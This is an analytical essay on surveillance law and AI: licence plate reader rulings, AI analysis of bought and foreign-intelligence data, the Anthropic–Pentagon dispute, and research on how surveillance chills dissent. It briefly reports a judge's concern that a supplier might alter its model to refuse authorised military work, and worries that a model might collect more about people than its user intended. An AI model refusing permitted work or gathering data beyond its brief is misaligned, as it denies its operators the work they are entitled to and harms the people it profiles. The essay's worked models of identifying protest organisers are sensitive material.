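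Norfolk's 176 cameras stand in 75 clusters across 66 square miles, about one cluster for every 23 miles of road. The system made two or three full matches of each plaintiff's plate a day, compared with 101 location points a day in *Carpenter*, although both cars were among the 5% that it recorded most often. On days with more than one match, the sightings were on average 2.5 to 3.5 miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart. Davis compared the result to laying a sheet of black paper with 75 holes in it over the aerial photographs of Baltimore. He agreed that such a network could become too intrusive at some point, but concluded that Norfolk's had not yet done so.

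Judge Sara Hill reached the opposite result in Oklahoma on 1 October. Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, took an interest in Melisa Kyle's car because it had California plates. He searched Flock's database, giving "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, though he had not yet seen a violation, according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026). The search returned more than 50 records from a month of driving, including a short trip to the California border. Alaniz stopped Kyle, gave her a warning for a traffic offence, then held her until a police dog arrived. Officers found methamphetamine in the car.

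Hill threw out the evidence. She drew heavily on *Chatrie* and answered the point about public roads by noting that phones move in public too. Smalley quotes her argument from scale, that plate readers are "not targeted on a single individual" because they collect information about every passing vehicle and supply it to the police on demand. But Hill also wrote that the cameras become a constitutional problem when the police can catalogue someone's whereabouts "over an extended period of time", so the quantity of data about one person still mattered to her reasoning.

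A day later a California court dismissed *SIREN v. San Jose*, in which two non-profit groups had challenged warrantless searches of the records from nearly 500 cameras. The groups based their claim on California's constitution, so the ruling doesn't directly contradict Hill's.

| Case | Cameras | Records of the person | Per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2024 | Richmond's network | 3 in 30 days | 0.1 | No search |
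| *Schmidt v. Norfolk* | 176 | 42 to 63 in 21 days | 2 to 3 | No search |
| *Kyle* | Flock's national network | Over 50 in a month | About 1.7 | Search |
| *SIREN v. San Jose* | Nearly 500 | Nobody's in particular | | Dismissed |

The Norfolk row multiplies the daily matches by the 21 days the city keeps its data. The amount of data can't explain the split, because the cameras recorded Schmidt and Arrington more often than Kyle. Timing may explain part of it, since Davis ruled five months before *Chatrie*. It also mattered that a deputy had searched for Kyle on little more than a whim, which makes the danger easier to see than in a lawsuit by two people the police had left alone. The main difference, though, is that Davis asked how much of a driver's life the cameras captured, while Hill paid more attention to how many drivers were in the database and how easily an officer could look them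 up.

None of these rulings is secure. The Kyle ruling binds no other court, and three other federal courts in Oklahoma had ruled the other way, according to *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026). Flock expects a higher court to overturn it. In early October the authorities had not said whether they would appeal. If they do, the appeals court may not have to rule on plate readers, because Hill also found that Alaniz had unlawfully prolonged the stop, and that could be enough to exclude the drugs. *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* (Nishar and Crocker, 2026) calls San Jose's network "inescapable", and the groups' lawyers there say they will appeal.

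The Norfolk appeal matters most because it is before the Fourth Circuit, which decided the Baltimore case and later split seven to seven over whether the police had searched Chatrie's data. The drivers' lawyers filed their *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) in April, before the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie*. A week later, in its *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the Policing Project urged the judges to look at what the technology can do. The city's best argument after *Chatrie* is that Kagan stressed that phones follow people indoors, where plate readers can't. But Baltimore's planes couldn't see indoors either, and the Fourth Circuit still held that looking at their pictures was a search.

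### How many cameras?

Davis thought it impossible to say how many records would be too many, but he said the result might be different if a city had a camera at one street corner, "and the next, and the next". His figures allow a rough estimate of how far Norfolk is from that point.

To match *Carpenter*'s 101 points a day, Norfolk would need between 5,900 and 8,900 cameras if sightings rose in proportion to the number of cameras. At Sacra's price, that would cost $14 million to $21 million a year. The city would actually need more, because it has already put cameras at its busiest junctions and later ones would see less traffic. But 101 points is a strange standard for a car, because a phone keeps reporting its position while its owner sleeps, and most cars are parked for most of the day.

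A more useful measure may be the chance that a driver can get anywhere unseen. Suppose a typical drive passes 20 junctions, and a share p of all junctions, chosen at random, have cameras that catch every car. Then

chance of at least one sighting = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>20</sup>

| Junctions with cameras | Chance of at least one sighting per drive | Average sightings per drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 0.2 |
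| 5% | 64% | 1 |
| 10% | 88% | 2 |
| 20% | 99% | 4 |

A city with cameras at a randomly chosen fifth of its junctions would record part of nearly every drive. Real cities could do this with fewer cameras, because they don't choose junctions at random. Drivers would have no practical way to avoid the system, but a judge looking for a complete record of a person's movements could still find large gaps, because the cameras would miss about four-fifths of the junctions on each route.

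Another awkward consequence of Davis's approach is that police would need a warrant only after cameras had become cheap enough for the city to put them nearly everywhere. Until then, police could search without one because there would be too few cameras to follow people closely, and drivers would be relying mainly on the expense to keep the number down. Courts would also have to reconsider whether a warrant was needed whenever a city added cameras, as Norfolk was planning to do when the residents sued.

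The argument from scale also has a threshold problem. If access to a record of everyone is a search, then looking up even the three photographs in the Virginia case would be a search, provided the database was big enough. One camera outside a bank is not a record of everyone, and a national network comes close, but there is no natural place to draw the line between them. As with Gray and Citron's test, though, officers would know before they searched whether they needed a warrant. Under a test based on quantity, Alaniz could not have known whether he needed one until he saw how many records of Kyle's car the search returned.

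Whose cameras a judge counts also matters. Davis considered those in Norfolk, where the police also had access to 43 private ones. Alaniz could search Flock's national network, which records the average vehicle around 70 times a month, so Kyle's 50 or so records were not unusual. If judges count every camera an officer can search, a town with a single camera could cross the line by joining the network.

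## Analysing data the state already holds or can buy

The deputy who looked up Melisa Kyle's car had to enter her number plate and read the results himself. A language model could search the same records, along with everything else his office holds, and give him a list of drivers nobody had thought to look up. If the police obtained every record lawfully, someone could argue that nothing new has happened to those drivers, because the police have only read their own files faster.

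### Can a machine invade anyone's privacy?

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, made a well-known version of this defence in The Washington Post in December 2005, just after the press revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was intercepting Americans' international calls without warrants. Posner argued that a machine can't invade privacy by collecting or sifting data, because a computer isn't sentient. He added that sifting protects people, since it keeps most of their messages away from intelligence officers. On this view, harm begins only when a person sees what the machine has selected. Most email users seem to take this view of spam filters and don't feel spied on, even though the filters scan every message.

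In *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (2011), the law professor Matthew Tokson used a similar idea to argue for protecting people from the state. He argued that people keep their privacy in information that only automated systems have handled, so the third-party doctrine shouldn't strip that information of constitutional protection. In *Smith*, the Supreme Court had treated dialling a number as telling it to the telephone company, although only a switch had received it.

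Together, the two arguments put the government in an awkward position. If a machine doesn't count as a reader, Smith told nobody anything by dialling, and if it does, the government's own machines are readers too. The government could answer that telephone company staff could look at the numbers whenever they liked, but officials can also look at whatever their software has sorted.

Suppose a model reads the messages of everyone in a city of a million people, 1,000 of whom are helping to organise a protest. It outputs only a ranked list of the 100 people it rates most likely to be organisers, and 60 of them are organisers.

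Posner's argument works well for the people who aren't on the list. Nobody has seen their messages, and the police chief who gets the list learns almost nothing about them, since the chance that any one of them is an organiser only falls from 0.1% to 0.094%. The argument works badly for the 100 people on the list. Each now has, on average, a 60% chance of being an organiser, although no officer has read their messages. Posner had in mind software that picked out messages for officers to read. If people lost privacy only when an officer read their messages, a model that identified likely organisers without that step would never invade anyone's privacy. That can't be right, so his argument has to count the model's conclusion as a loss of privacy too.

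Tokson's argument would protect the messages while only a company's machines had handled them, so the police would normally need a warrant before their model could start reading. It gives less protection once the police hold the messages lawfully, because the idea that only reading by a human counts then favours the police.

In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that letting a dog sniff the outside of a lawfully stopped car was not a search, because the dog could reveal only illegal drugs. That reasoning might also cover a model that reported nothing but known images of child abuse. It doesn't cover the chief's list, because organising a protest is legal and 40 of the people on the list weren't organising one.

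*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, defends a broader version of Posner's position. It argues that an intrusion occurs only if information leaves the automated system in a form people can observe, either as words on a screen or as an effect in the world. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises intelligence gathering inside the United States, gave a hypothetical example of such an effect, in which software puts an American on a no-fly list without human involvement. Nobody would have read the information, but the passenger's being unable to board the plane would be an observable effect.

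On this theory, the list intrudes on the 100 people it names, but what the model has worked out about everyone else does not intrude on them. Yet the chief could ask tomorrow for a list of people having affairs, and the other 999,900 would again depend on his restraint. Justice Kagan objected to that kind of access in *Chatrie*, even though the police had looked at only a small part of Google's records. Orin Kerr also ties intrusion to human observation, but according to the note he leaves AI-based queries out of his analysis because the models are so hard to see into.

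### Hesse and Hamburg

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a different approach on 16 February 2023. Police in the state of Hesse were using hessenDATA, a platform built on software from the American company Palantir, thousands of times a year to join files they already held in separate systems. Hamburg had passed a law similar to Hesse's but was not yet using it. The Society for Civil Rights, a German campaign group, organised a challenge to both laws.

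The court treated automated analysis as an interference with informational self-determination, the right it had recognised in the census case, and found that two things make the interference serious. The first is the original collection. If the police bugged a flat to investigate one crime, using the recording for another purpose continues that intrusion, so it needs a new justification. The second is the analysis itself, because it can produce knowledge that none of the files contained. The judges accepted that police officers have always put facts together, but thought software went further because it could handle far more data and more complicated connections, and could come close to producing full profiles of people.

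How much the analysis weighs depends on the data and the method. The table applies the court's main factors to two invented examples.

| Factor | Looking up a suspect's old addresses | Ranking everyone in the files by how dangerous they seem |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and sensitivity of the data | One entry in one file | All files, including those from wiretaps |
| People who gave the police no cause | Hardly any | Witnesses, victims and many others |
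| What the police learn | A fact they had already recorded | A new judgement about each person |
| Risk of error and discrimination | Low | Possibly high, and hard to measure |
| Whether anyone can trace the result | Easily | Often not |

The court was especially wary of self-learning systems, because people may be unable to follow how these systems reach a result. When the analysis is seriously intrusive, the police may use it only to protect particularly important interests, such as someone's life, and only if facts already point to a specific danger. A legislature can allow analysis on weaker grounds if it limits the data and the methods enough. Hesse and Hamburg had set hardly any such limits, yet they let the police use the software to prevent crimes before there was any specific danger. The court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately and let Hesse keep using its own, with restrictions,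 until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

This approach handles the ranked list better than Posner's argument does, because nobody has to find the moment when a machine's reading becomes a person's. It also contradicts the claim that AI only makes surveillance cheaper, at least for heavy analysis, since better software makes analysing the same files more intrusive. But the approach is vague. A police force can't work out from the judgment exactly how intrusive a new tool is, and two reasonable lawyers could disagree about which side of the line it falls on. Posner could also fairly reply that a good model might clear innocent people sooner and leave officers with fewer files to read.

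### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

American constitutional law regulates how the police obtain information much more than what they do with it afterwards. This matters most when agencies don't have to compel anyone to hand it over. After *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the police normally need a warrant to make a company disclose a phone's location history. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that agencies buy similar data without a warrant, on the view that *Carpenter* covers compelled disclosure but not purchases.

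The military has bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with over 98 million downloads, and access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, includes a brief supporting Anthropic and lists five Pentagon agencies that bought records that can reveal Americans' web browsing.

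US Special Operations Command bought Locate X, a product that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and check where else any of them has been. Police in *Chatrie* got much the same information from Google, but they had to apply to a judge, and Google made them narrow their request.

There is a decent argument for allowing such purchases. A retailer or a foreign spy agency can buy the same file, and it seems strange to bar only the US government from buying it. Phone users also accepted the apps' terms, though few can have read them. And agencies don't always use all the data they buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency kept its American location data in a separate database that analysts could search only with internal approval. Its officials told Congress in 2021 that they had given that approval five times in two and a half years.

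But the state, unlike a retailer, can arrest people. Advisers to the Director of National Intelligence, whom the ACLU and CDT quote, acknowledged in 2022 that commercial data increases the government's power. They also wrote that the government would never have been permitted to make billions of people carry tracking devices, and that smartphones have had the same effect. Both politics and cost had limited this kind of tracking, and agencies got round both limits by buying data that advertisers had already paid to collect.

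Older tools, such as the Palantir program FALCON-SA that immigration officers used, joined datasets by a shared name or telephone number. Just Security explains that a language model can join them without either. An analyst can start from a characteristic instead of a person, and ask who in the data is likely to join a protest against immigration raids or organise an anti-abortion rally.

During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to watch civil rights groups, anti-war demonstrators and women's liberation groups. It kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 per agent. At the FBI salary that Bankston and Soltani used, 1,500 agents would cost $196 million a year. If researching one person with an AI agent cost $4, the top of the range that Lermen and colleagues reported, researching 100,000 people would cost $400,000. This comparison slightly overstates the AI agent's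 advantage, because the Army's agents also infiltrated meetings, where people may have said things they never put in writing.

Some of the model's answers would be wrong. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that they were right by 20% to 60%. An analyst may still act on a doubtful name, because ignoring a correct warning is usually worse for a career than following up a false one. The government's 2024 policy on commercial data does little about this, since it leaves each agency to decide which data are sensitive and which safeguards to apply.

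### Searching foreign intelligence for Americans

Intelligence agencies also hold a large store of Americans' messages collected while targeting foreigners. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The surveillance court approves the procedures rather than each target. When an American writes to one of those foreigners, the message may be stored in a database that agents can later search for an American by name.

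Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, for the first time since it passed the law in 2008. Collection continued under an approval the surveillance court had given in March, which lasts until March 2027, according to ARI's *Security Without a Blank Check*. In November, intelligence chiefs and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. As of 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), it was still unsettled whether renewal would go into the annual defence bill. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that two leading Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pushing for renewal before the newly elected Congress took over.

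Much of the debate in Congress is about whether agents should need a warrant to search for an American. The rules already require an analyst to have a foreign intelligence purpose, avoid overly broad terms and write down a factual reason before searching. These rules suit an analyst who types in a name or an email address. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* argues that the agencies probably now use something closer to a modern search engine, in which a model turns every document into a vector and finds messages by their meaning. A search for people angry about a military base could then find someone who never used any of those words. The details are secret, so the paper's account of what the agencies use is an informed guess.

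The surveillance court has approved two such changes. In 2023 it let the NSA treat "processing" as separate from searching. Processing includes any automatic step that identifies, labels or organises messages, provided the system neither shows them to a person nor acts on them. In 2024 it approved a CIA tool that mines data as they arrive but returns results only when an analyst makes a query. The court reasoned that privacy concerns arise when a person or an algorithm inspects information about an American, or when somebody puts that information to use.

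So the court accepts Posner's argument for sorting messages but not for acting on them. If a system labelled every sender as it stored the messages, including by how likely they were to organise a protest, the labelling might count as processing, which needs no reason for any particular person. Producing the list would count as a query, which does need one. According to the note, this requirement rules out a model that starts searches itself, because a model probably can't produce a factual reason for looking someone up before it has seen the data.

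Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that language models erode the rules meant to protect Americans. Analysts have to justify a query in writing, but that safeguard is weaker when one query can cover many people. A traditional query about one email address returns that person's messages, while a single question to a language model can draw on thousands of people's messages and return names the analyst had never heard. The ban on overly broad terms should stop the worst questions if it is enforced, but the note calls the FBI's record of following its query rules "especially egregious".

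One American court has come close to the German view that a later search is an intrusion in its own right. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York reasoned that searching stored Section 702 data for an American is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment and must itself be reasonable. It was concerned about the huge volume of messages and the gap between collecting them and looking at them. A trial judge later ruled in the same case that agents had needed a warrant for some of their searches, but did not suppress the evidence. The surveillance court, by contrast, considers the whole scheme together and finds that the limits on targets, storage and searches make the searches reasonable. The note favours that approach because messages to foreign intelligence targets reveal a narrower slice of an American's life than a phone does. This reasoning is strong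 for a person who wrote to one target, but weaker if the same model can also draw on location and browsing data that the agency has bought.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over one supplier's contract terms tested how much of this analysis the US government thought it could lawfully do. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these terms.

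In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It told officials in an email that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans", in ways the law wasn't written to address. It also thought Claude might collect more about Americans than a user intended.

The disagreement was partly about bought data. The Spokesman-Review, citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic would let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but would not let the Pentagon use it to collect and analyse commercial bulk data on Americans. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* quotes the same newspaper's examples of what the Pentagon wanted covered, such as location and web browsing data.

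On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. He said that otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on the 26th. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. He also argued that where mass domestic surveillance is legal, it is only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. His example, a version of the aggregation argument, was bought data, which AI can assemble into a full picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale".

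In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, says that the department has "no interest" in turning AI on Americans in this way, and that mass surveillance of them is illegal. If so, the Pentagon would have given up little by accepting a clause that forbade it. The dispute makes more sense if the two sides meant different things by "mass surveillance". Just Security concludes that the government doesn't count buying data as surveillance, so software that profiles millions of people from bought records could be lawful and fall outside the government's definition of mass surveillance.

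The Pentagon had a better argument that didn't depend on that definition. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. In a democracy, elected officials and courts are supposed to decide what the military may do, and voters can't remove a company's chief executive. Even a redundant clause could lead to arguments with a supplier over its meaning during an operation. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, stressing the uncertainty when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

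Other critics thought Anthropic's terms allowed too much. Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead* questions where Anthropic drew the line, because the foreign intelligence it was willing to let Claude analyse also contains Americans' messages. Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* objects that such limits don't protect people in the rest of the world. Anthropic's defenders can reply that only a partial limit was available, and that Section 702 surveillance, unlike the use of bought data, at least has a court and written procedures.

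On the afternoon of the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts because of the danger of sabotage or spying. He made the designation formal on 3 March.

OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. After a backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced extra terms in early March. Under these terms, the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberately tracking people with bought personal data. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense* adds that the contract leaves out the NSA.

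OpenAI's terms restrict the use of bought data more than the law does. The Pentagon accepted them days after punishing Anthropic for wanting something similar, which is puzzling. It may have done so because the terms present the ban as consistent with existing law, which may leave government lawyers more room to decide what the ban covers. Words such as "intentionally" could also allow an analysis that incidentally includes Americans. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks.

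### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: Judge Rita Lin blocks the government's measures | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
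| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect, which left only its claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin doubted that this distrust was genuine, because officials had kept negotiating with the company after the designation and had told it that they were "very close".

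The majority in Washington gave the Pentagon more benefit of the doubt, though Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. That fear is easier to understand for future versions of Claude, which Anthropic would train, than for versions already on the Pentagon's own systems.

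On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

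Both cases concern what the government may do to a supplier that refuses to help, not whether it may run a language model over bought data. Lin (2026) made clear in March that the Pentagon remained free to switch to another company's AI. Even if Anthropic wins both cases, the Pentagon can still buy the location and browsing records of millions of Americans and look for another company willing to analyse them.

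## What surveillance does to dissent

People who learn that the state can buy or search their browsing records may change what they read, even if no analyst ever looks them up. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, meaning that people avoid something lawful because they think someone may be watching. Police can also use surveillance to identify the organisers of a protest and arrest them before it starts, which can weaken opposition without the public noticing.

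People restrain themselves when they believe they may be watched, so even a broken camera can have this effect if nobody knows it is broken. Early arrests, however, depend on what the state actually knows, and they work best when the targets don't suspect they are being watched. One sign that would weaken the claim that AI only makes surveillance cheaper is self-restraint among people who aren't suspected of anything.

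### Reading about terrorism after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked about the agency's surveillance of the internet. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia. Penney chose 48 articles that matched the terrorism keywords the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles received over 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

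Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the disclosures than before. Since interest in terrorism might have been changing anyway, Penney also fitted this model:

views = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × month + β<sub>2</sub> × after + β<sub>3</sub> × months since June 2013

"After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. β<sub>1</sub> is the old trend, β<sub>2</sub> the sudden change and β<sub>3</sub> the change in trend.

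The page on Hamas distorted the results. It received 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, during wars in Gaza, compared with about 72,000 in an average month otherwise. Views of the remaining articles fell by 24% at once, and a monthly rise of about 41,000 became a monthly fall of 26,000. If the Hamas page is included, the sudden fall is larger but the trend does not clearly change, so the evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving it out. The wars are a good reason to leave it out, but the traffic during them also suggests that people stop worrying about surveillance, or never think of it, when they badly want to know something.

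Penney compared the terrorism articles with others that should not have worried anyone.

| Articles | Fall in June 2013 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | 24% | Yes |
| The 30 most sensitive of these | 26% | Yes |
| 23 on domestic security | 19% | No |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Traffic to the most sensitive articles fell by 7 percentage points more than traffic to those on domestic security, and by 24 points more than traffic to those on infrastructure. Penney subtracts the fall in all Wikipedia traffic and gets 10 or 11 points, about twice the 5% fall that an earlier study found in sensitive Google searches. A statistically significant fall in one group and an insignificant fall in another don't prove that the two differ. However, correcting for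 the similarity between one month's traffic and the next widens the gap with domestic security, to a 25% fall for the most sensitive articles against 7% for those on domestic security.

The long-term result is less convincing. If views would otherwise have kept rising at the old rate, the model implies that by August 2014 the terrorism articles had lost nearly half their readers. It seems more likely that the rise would have slowed anyway.

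Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). He treats this as a sign of a chilling effect because it was higher than the ratings for other worries. But the average is below the midpoint of 3, which is consistent with a minority of readers staying away while most carry on. The traffic figures count views, not people, so they can't show who stopped reading or whether those readers found the same information elsewhere.

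American judges have been reluctant to accept this sort of harm. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a case about the Army's files on civilians, the Supreme Court held that a "subjective 'chill'" was not enough to sue over. In 2013, a few months before the Snowden disclosures, it called similar fears about the NSA too speculative. Self-censorship is hard to measure because nobody can observe what people would otherwise have read or said, and those who say they held back may be plaintiffs with a reason to claim it. Penney's method doesn't rely on their word, but reading an encyclopedia entry about dirty bombs is rather far from an act of dissent such as joining a march.

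### Getting used to it

In a newer study, *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two survey experiments with a total of over 2,000 internet users in China. All participants read about the benefits of digital surveillance, and randomly chosen groups also read about how the state uses it for control, for example to monitor the whole population or repress particular people. All participants then judged four increasingly intrusive measures, beginning with cameras in public places. People could accept one technology and turn against another when its risks became more obvious.

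This is evidence about opinions and doesn't show that anyone held back from doing something. It may also understate objections, since respondents in China who worry about surveillance have an obvious reason not to say so in an online survey.

The political scientist Xu Xu found that both digital surveillance and surveillance by people deter political participation, according to Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022). He used an experiment, a national survey and a comparison based on a deadly explosion in Tianjin in 2015. But he argues that people resent digital surveillance less because it doesn't put an informer in their private lives, so he expects digital surveillance to spread quickly without much resistance.

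The deterrent may fade, however. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, find that monitoring makes people in China more likely to comply in everyday matters, partly because they watch themselves and one another. The effect weakens as they get used to the monitoring and revise their guesses about what happens to people who disobey. That makes sense for minor rules, since someone who crosses against the lights for a month without a fine learns that the cameras may not lead to fines. They learn much less about what would happen to someone who organised a strike.

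Cheap enforcement could also slow the fading. If software fined people every time, they would have no reason to conclude that nobody was watching.

### Counties with more informers

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied heavily on ordinary people as informers. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) examines whether counties with more informers were still worse off after German reunification in 1990. A simple comparison could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in counties that were already poor or discontented.

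The researchers therefore compare counties near administrative borders. Neighbouring counties tend to have similar people and jobs, but those on opposite sides of a border could have different numbers of informers because of how the Stasi organised itself. The researchers use an instrumental variable, a statistical method for isolating one source of variation, to study only the differences in informer numbers that came from this organisation rather than from conditions in the counties.

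Counties with more informers had persistently lower trust after reunification, both in other people and in institutions. They also had lower incomes, higher unemployment and less self-employment. In an earlier version of the paper, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2016) also reported less social activity and more people moving away. The method assumes that nothing else important changed at the borders. If officials on one side had also built better roads or run better factories, the comparison would partly measure the effects of those differences.

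It is harder to say what this means for cameras and software. Anyone in East Germany could be an informer, including a colleague or friend, so it isn't surprising that people came to trust each other less. Xu's argument suggests that a state using software might avoid some of this damage. That would be better for neighbours, but it would also remove one of the ways mass surveillance used to harm the regime itself.

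### Who goes first

Someone has to start a protest, but many people who would join a crowd of thousands will stay home if they expect to protest alone. The sociologist Mark Granovetter called the number of others a person needs to see before joining that person's threshold.

Suppose 10,000 people in a city would protest if enough others did. Ten of them are willing to organise a protest and turn up first. If at least three of the ten appear, their friends join them, then the friends' friends, and eventually everyone else. Otherwise nobody follows. The police can stop the protest by detaining eight people, or 0.08% of those who would have taken part.

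The police don't know who the ten are. Suppose their records cover a share s of the population, chosen at random, and their software recognises every organiser in the records. Then

chance of finding at least eight = 45s<sup>8</sup>(1 − s)<sup>2</sup> + 10s<sup>9</sup>(1 − s) + s<sup>10</sup>

| Share of population covered | Chance of stopping the protest |
|---|---|
| 31% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 68% |
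| 90% | 93% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% |

For a state that fears protests, covering half the city is almost useless, but covering nine-tenths is almost as good as covering all of it. The state therefore has a reason to watch people who have never done anything, because it can't tell beforehand which of them will be the first to protest.

Real police would do better than the table's figures at low coverage, because they already have some idea whom to watch. They would do worse at high coverage, because software misses people and other organisers can take over. Arrests can also provoke the protest they were meant to prevent.

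Fear can protect the regime even when it is too weak to keep the organisers at home, because it can make everyone else wait for more of them to appear. If greater fear makes people wait until six organisers appear, the police need to detain only five of the ten. When half the city is in police records, this extra caution raises the police's chance of stopping the protest from 5% to 62%.

### Public goods or arrests

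In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) bases a theory of dictatorship on the idea that people who fear punishment hide their views. Opponents of a regime therefore don't know how many others agree with them, and the regime doesn't know who its opponents are. Xu divides opponents into radicals, who are likely to organise protests, and moderates, who might join.

A regime that can't identify the radicals can still keep moderates from protesting by giving everybody benefits, such as better welfare or healthcare. Xu calls this nonexclusive co-optation. It is expensive and doesn't win over the radicals, but they can't do much without the moderates. If the regime can identify the radicals, it can arrest them instead, which is cheaper. Better surveillance should therefore lead to more political arrests and less generous public services.

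A small example shows where the regime would switch. Suppose enough public spending to prevent a protest costs 10 million yuan, surveillance and arrests cost 2 million, and a protest that goes ahead costs the regime 40 million. If p is the chance that arrests stop the protest, repression is cheaper when

2 + 40 × (1 − p) < 10

which means when p is above 80%. In the city with ten organisers, the regime would choose public spending with 80% coverage, at which repression has an expected cost of about 15 million yuan. It would choose arrests with 90% coverage, at which the cost falls to about 5 million. A modest improvement in surveillance could change the whole policy.

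Xu tested his theory on China's Golden Shield Project, a police system that the government introduced in stages. The early stage linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist bought a ticket to take a complaint to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could send officers to stop the journey. About 40 prefectures (administrative areas made up of several counties) had finished this stage by 2005, well ahead of the rest. Xu compared how spending changed in their counties with how it changed elsewhere.

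Counties with the finished system spent an estimated 3.6% to 11.6% more on public security, depending on the method. In one set of estimates, their security spending rose by 28.8 million yuan more per county than elsewhere, while welfare spending rose by 30.7 million less and agricultural spending by 9.9 million less. Welfare spending didn't fall in absolute terms. The combined shortfall in welfare and agriculture was larger than the extra security spending, so Xu doubts that the police simply used up money meant for welfare.

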